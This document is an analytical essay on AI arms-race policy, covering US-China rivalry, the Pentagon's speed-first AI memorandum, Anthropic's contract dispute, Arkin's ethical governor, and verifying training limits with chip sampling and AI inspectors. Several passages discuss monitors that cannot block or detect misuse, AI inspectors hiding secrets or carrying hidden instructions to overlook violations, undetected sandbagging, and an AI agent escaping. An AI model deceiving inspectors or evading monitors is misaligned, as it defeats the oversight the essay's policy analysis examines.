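Rivalry between states over AI makes war more likely for three reasons. Governments would be tempted to let AI make military decisions faster than people can, perhaps even about nuclear weapons. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each side could enter a crisis believing it was the stronger. And a state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and his co-authors see reasons to doubt that a state would do this. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not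 destroy the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and his co-authors think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

That is also when Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to slow down and work on safety. China would have to believe that the Americans had really slowed down, at the very time when being wrong would be most dangerous for China.

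The risk of losing control of the technology is new to arms races. A race leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together. Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on an American government that wants to use its lead to improve safety, and Rendall and his co-authors see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator in the United States.

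These arguments are strongest if China is not yet racing, because an American sprint might then create the competition it was meant to win. The two authors cited research by Ó hÉigeartaigh in their earlier paper, and they also point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The US government has even let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, which gain from a race and know more about AI than the officials they advise. Such lobbying raises the government's estimate of *L* in the formula above.

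However, a government's public behaviour is weak evidence of what it does in secret, and Alibaba has announced that it wants to build superintelligence. If China would press ahead whatever the United States did, racing would still be dangerous, but American restraint would do less to avoid the dangers.

Rendall and his co-authors recommend sharing safety research with rivals, since no state gains if another loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is limited because a method that makes AI follow orders reliably also makes it more useful to the army that owns it, whereas these devices do not make a warhead more powerful.

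### Two governments reject a slowdown

Collins reports that when the heads of the leading American companies called for slower development in September 2026, Beijing dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and "serve no one's interests".

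Guo's words do not rule out an agreement on AI. He objected to confrontation, and he had grounds to, because Amodei had asked for a slowdown in the same essay in which he called a Chinese lead a danger to the world. Amodei's plan also put coordination among democracies before any agreement with China. A government that is behind can see such a proposal as an attempt to stop the race while the other side is ahead.

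Trump rejected a slowdown because China would catch up. He told reporters that the United States was leading China "and, frankly, I want to keep it that way". Each government therefore had a reason to distrust the proposal even if it did not believe that AI was safe.

### The Pentagon chooses speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the US defence department, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum dated 9 January. The department's head, Pete Hegseth, wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and told it to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

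Hegseth did not define imperfect alignment, estimate either risk or say how much misalignment would be too much. The memorandum does not return to the subject, and its orders concern speed.

- The department must be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and this will be a "primary procurement criterion".
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not set by law. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers".
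- Managers of the main projects must report how fast they deploy AI. One of these projects is to develop agents for work that ranges from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.
- Within 180 days, every contract for AI services must let the department put the AI to "any lawful use".

A supplier that needs six weeks after a model's release to adapt its monitors would miss the 30-day target, so the target favours suppliers that do this work faster, do it before release, or skip it.

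The strongest defence of the strategy is that delay also leads to deaths if an enemy has better systems, and that an old model can be less reliable than a new one. Both points may be true of a program that summarises intelligence reports, but they are harder to apply to an agent that helps choose targets, and Hegseth did not distinguish between the two. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by how fast it adopts technology, "not by reliability or performance". This is slightly overstated, because Hegseth also asked for measures of AI's effect on missions, though not of how often it fails or disobeys.

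### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had supplied the department with Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security work, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while these limits were in force, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

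Amodei explained his concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons in his February statement. He said the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anybody's life. He thought weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement might one day be vital, but that today's AI was not reliable enough for them. He offered to help improve it, and says the department did not accept.

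At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hours later, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

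Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. She noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and were discussing work with its Mythos model, which made little sense if they feared sabotage. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate, narrower designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not the company's opinions. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably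 will.

The government has a serious argument. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that an essential supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. The appeals court described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an operation already under way. Amodei says the company never objected to a particular operation, but a commander would not want to discover mid-operation that the contract was unclear. Elected governments are also supposed to decide how a country fights, rather than executives such as Amodei, whom voters cannot remove.

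Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the hearing that "the model is still unpredictable". Amodei had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

Whichever ruling survives, Anthropic cannot make the department accept its limits. Even Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. A company can therefore refuse to sell to its own government unless the government accepts a safety condition, but the condition limits what the government does only if no competitor will sell on easier terms.

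OpenAI's terms are more permissive in one respect and stricter in another. The table draws on Lin's order, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, and Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Mass surveillance of Americans** | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| **Autonomous weapons** | Forbidden if lethal | Forbidden where law or policy requires human control |
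| **How the company could detect a breach** | It could not see how the department used Claude | It runs its own classifiers on a cloud-only service |

OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on the department's own policy, which the department can change. OpenAI believes its contract locks in the current rules, but *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the published wording that this appears to be wrong.

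Anthropic's promise was firmer, but the company had no way to enforce it. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but the monitor could not block them and Anthropic could not see the scores. OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a breach because it has classifiers, but a classifier may not be able to detect from a request to analyse an image that the answer will be used to guide a missile.

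### The ethical governor

Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons need guardrails that "don't exist today". Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had designed such a guardrail nearly two decades earlier. His "ethical governor" is a separate component that checks each attack an autonomous weapon proposes and vetoes any that would be unlawful. He named it after the governor that limits a steam engine's speed.

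Arkin, Ulam and Duncan describe a working version in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009).

1. The weapon's control software proposes an attack and describes the target and its surroundings.
2. The governor compares the proposal with prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the commander's rules of engagement. If the attack breaks any of them, the governor vetoes it.
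3. The governor then looks for an order that requires the attack. Without one, it vetoes the attack even if nothing forbids it.
4. Finally, it searches for a weapon and a firing position that would keep the expected harm to civilians acceptable for a target of that importance. If it finds none, the weapon does not fire.

The design makes holding fire the default, and people can read the rules. Arkin believed that such a machine could eventually behave better than soldiers because it feels no anger and, having no life to protect, can wait to be shot at. He cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians.

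Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in a computer simulation in which an armed drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The scenario was modelled on a real case in Afghanistan in which American forces had held their fire, and the governor blocked the attack. The simulation showed that a program can apply such rules once somebody has written them down and supplied the facts, but it did not test whether a weapon could establish those facts in a real battle.

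The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has long argued that machines cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians. Suppose a weapon observes 1,000 people, of whom 40 are fighters. It recognises 90% of the fighters but mistakes 5% of the civilians for fighters, so it identifies 36 fighters and 48 civilians as targets. A governor that reasons perfectly from this information would treat all 84 as lawful targets, although most are civilians.

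Judging proportionality is also difficult. The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but it does not specify how much harm a given advantage justifies. Somebody has to set that limit in advance, or at least a rule for calculating it, for situations nobody has yet seen.

The army that uses the governor also controls it. Arkin's design lets human operators override the governor and records their responsibility for doing so. An army that thinks it is losing could also loosen the rules of engagement or raise the limit on acceptable harm, and the governor would enforce the new settings. Hegseth's "any lawful use" language would not forbid a governor, since a governor is meant to prevent unlawful attacks. But a department that measures how quickly it deploys AI has little reason to delay deployment until it has a governor that works.

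### Inspecting a rival without learning its secrets

A government that accepts a 60% risk because it expects its rival to race would accept far less risk if it could see that the rival had stopped. Rendall and his co-authors therefore treat verification as a key question for any agreement to restrict superintelligence, along with whether states would tolerate the monitoring it requires.

Large training runs need many thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a copy of part of the model it is training. The owner would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would check whether the copies from a sample of chips matched the record, repeating short stretches of the training if necessary. If a hidden run used 1% of a data centre's chips, a random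 sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

Sampling cannot find an undeclared data centre, so inspectors would also have to trace chips from the factories. Limits on chips become less effective as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years. Rendall and his co-authors expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

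Chip records also reveal little about what a model can do or whether its owner has tested it. To find out, inspectors would have to examine the model and its training data, and no government would show these to a rival. An AI inspector might examine them instead. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov et al., 2025) suggests using a capable model as a referee between parties that distrust each other. The referee reads both parties' secrets, gives only an answer in a form they have agreed on, and keeps no memory of what it read.

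Under an arms agreement, an AI inspector might run on an isolated computer in the inspected country and answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether any training run had exceeded the agreed limit. One answer reveals very little, but 20 can distinguish among more than a million possibilities, so the two sides would also have to limit the number of questions.

| | What the inspected state must trust | What the inspecting state must trust |
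|---|---|---|
| **The AI inspector** | It will not hide secrets in its answers | It has no hidden instruction to overlook violations |
| **The computer** | It cannot send or store the data | It is running the agreed inspector |
| **The records** | The inspector will see only what the agreement covers | They are genuine and complete |

Choosing the inspector would be hard. Neither state would accept a model built in secret by the other. Both could study an open-weight model, but researchers cannot yet reliably find hidden behaviour by examining a model, as the auditing game on sandbagging showed. Each state could bring its own inspector and have people investigate when the inspectors disagreed. The inspected state could still hide instructions to the inspectors in its records, and both models might follow them if they make similar mistakes.

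The inspection would not have to be perfect. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of moderate danger, two racers could sustain a slowdown as long as each discovered cheating within about seven months. If an inspector had a 50% chance of missing a violation each month, independent of earlier months, the chance of missing it six months in a row would be less than 2%.

This work is still at an early stage. Shumailov and his co-authors showed only that models already solve some simple textbook problems this way, and no public agreement between states relies on an AI inspector. Building such an inspector would take time even if both governments wanted it, so the case *Pacing the Frontier* makes for preparing early applies here too.

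### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed that countries start with shared principles for AI. On 30 November 2026, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and will use that position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

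The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, which do not have to accept rules made in Brussels for their own armed forces and would likewise be bound by the compact only as far as they chose. The G20 works by consensus and cannot punish a member that breaks a commitment, so the compact would resemble the White House accord more than a law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. This could leave Britain waiting for governments that are in no hurry to agree.

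Human oversight is the easiest of the four aims to endorse, but also the easiest to reduce to a formality. An army could say that a person oversees its weapons even if that person has only three seconds to approve each strike. Independent checks would mean more, but they raise all the problems of inspection between rivals. Disclosing incidents may be the most promising place to start, because a government can report that an AI agent escaped, and how, without revealing how it was built.
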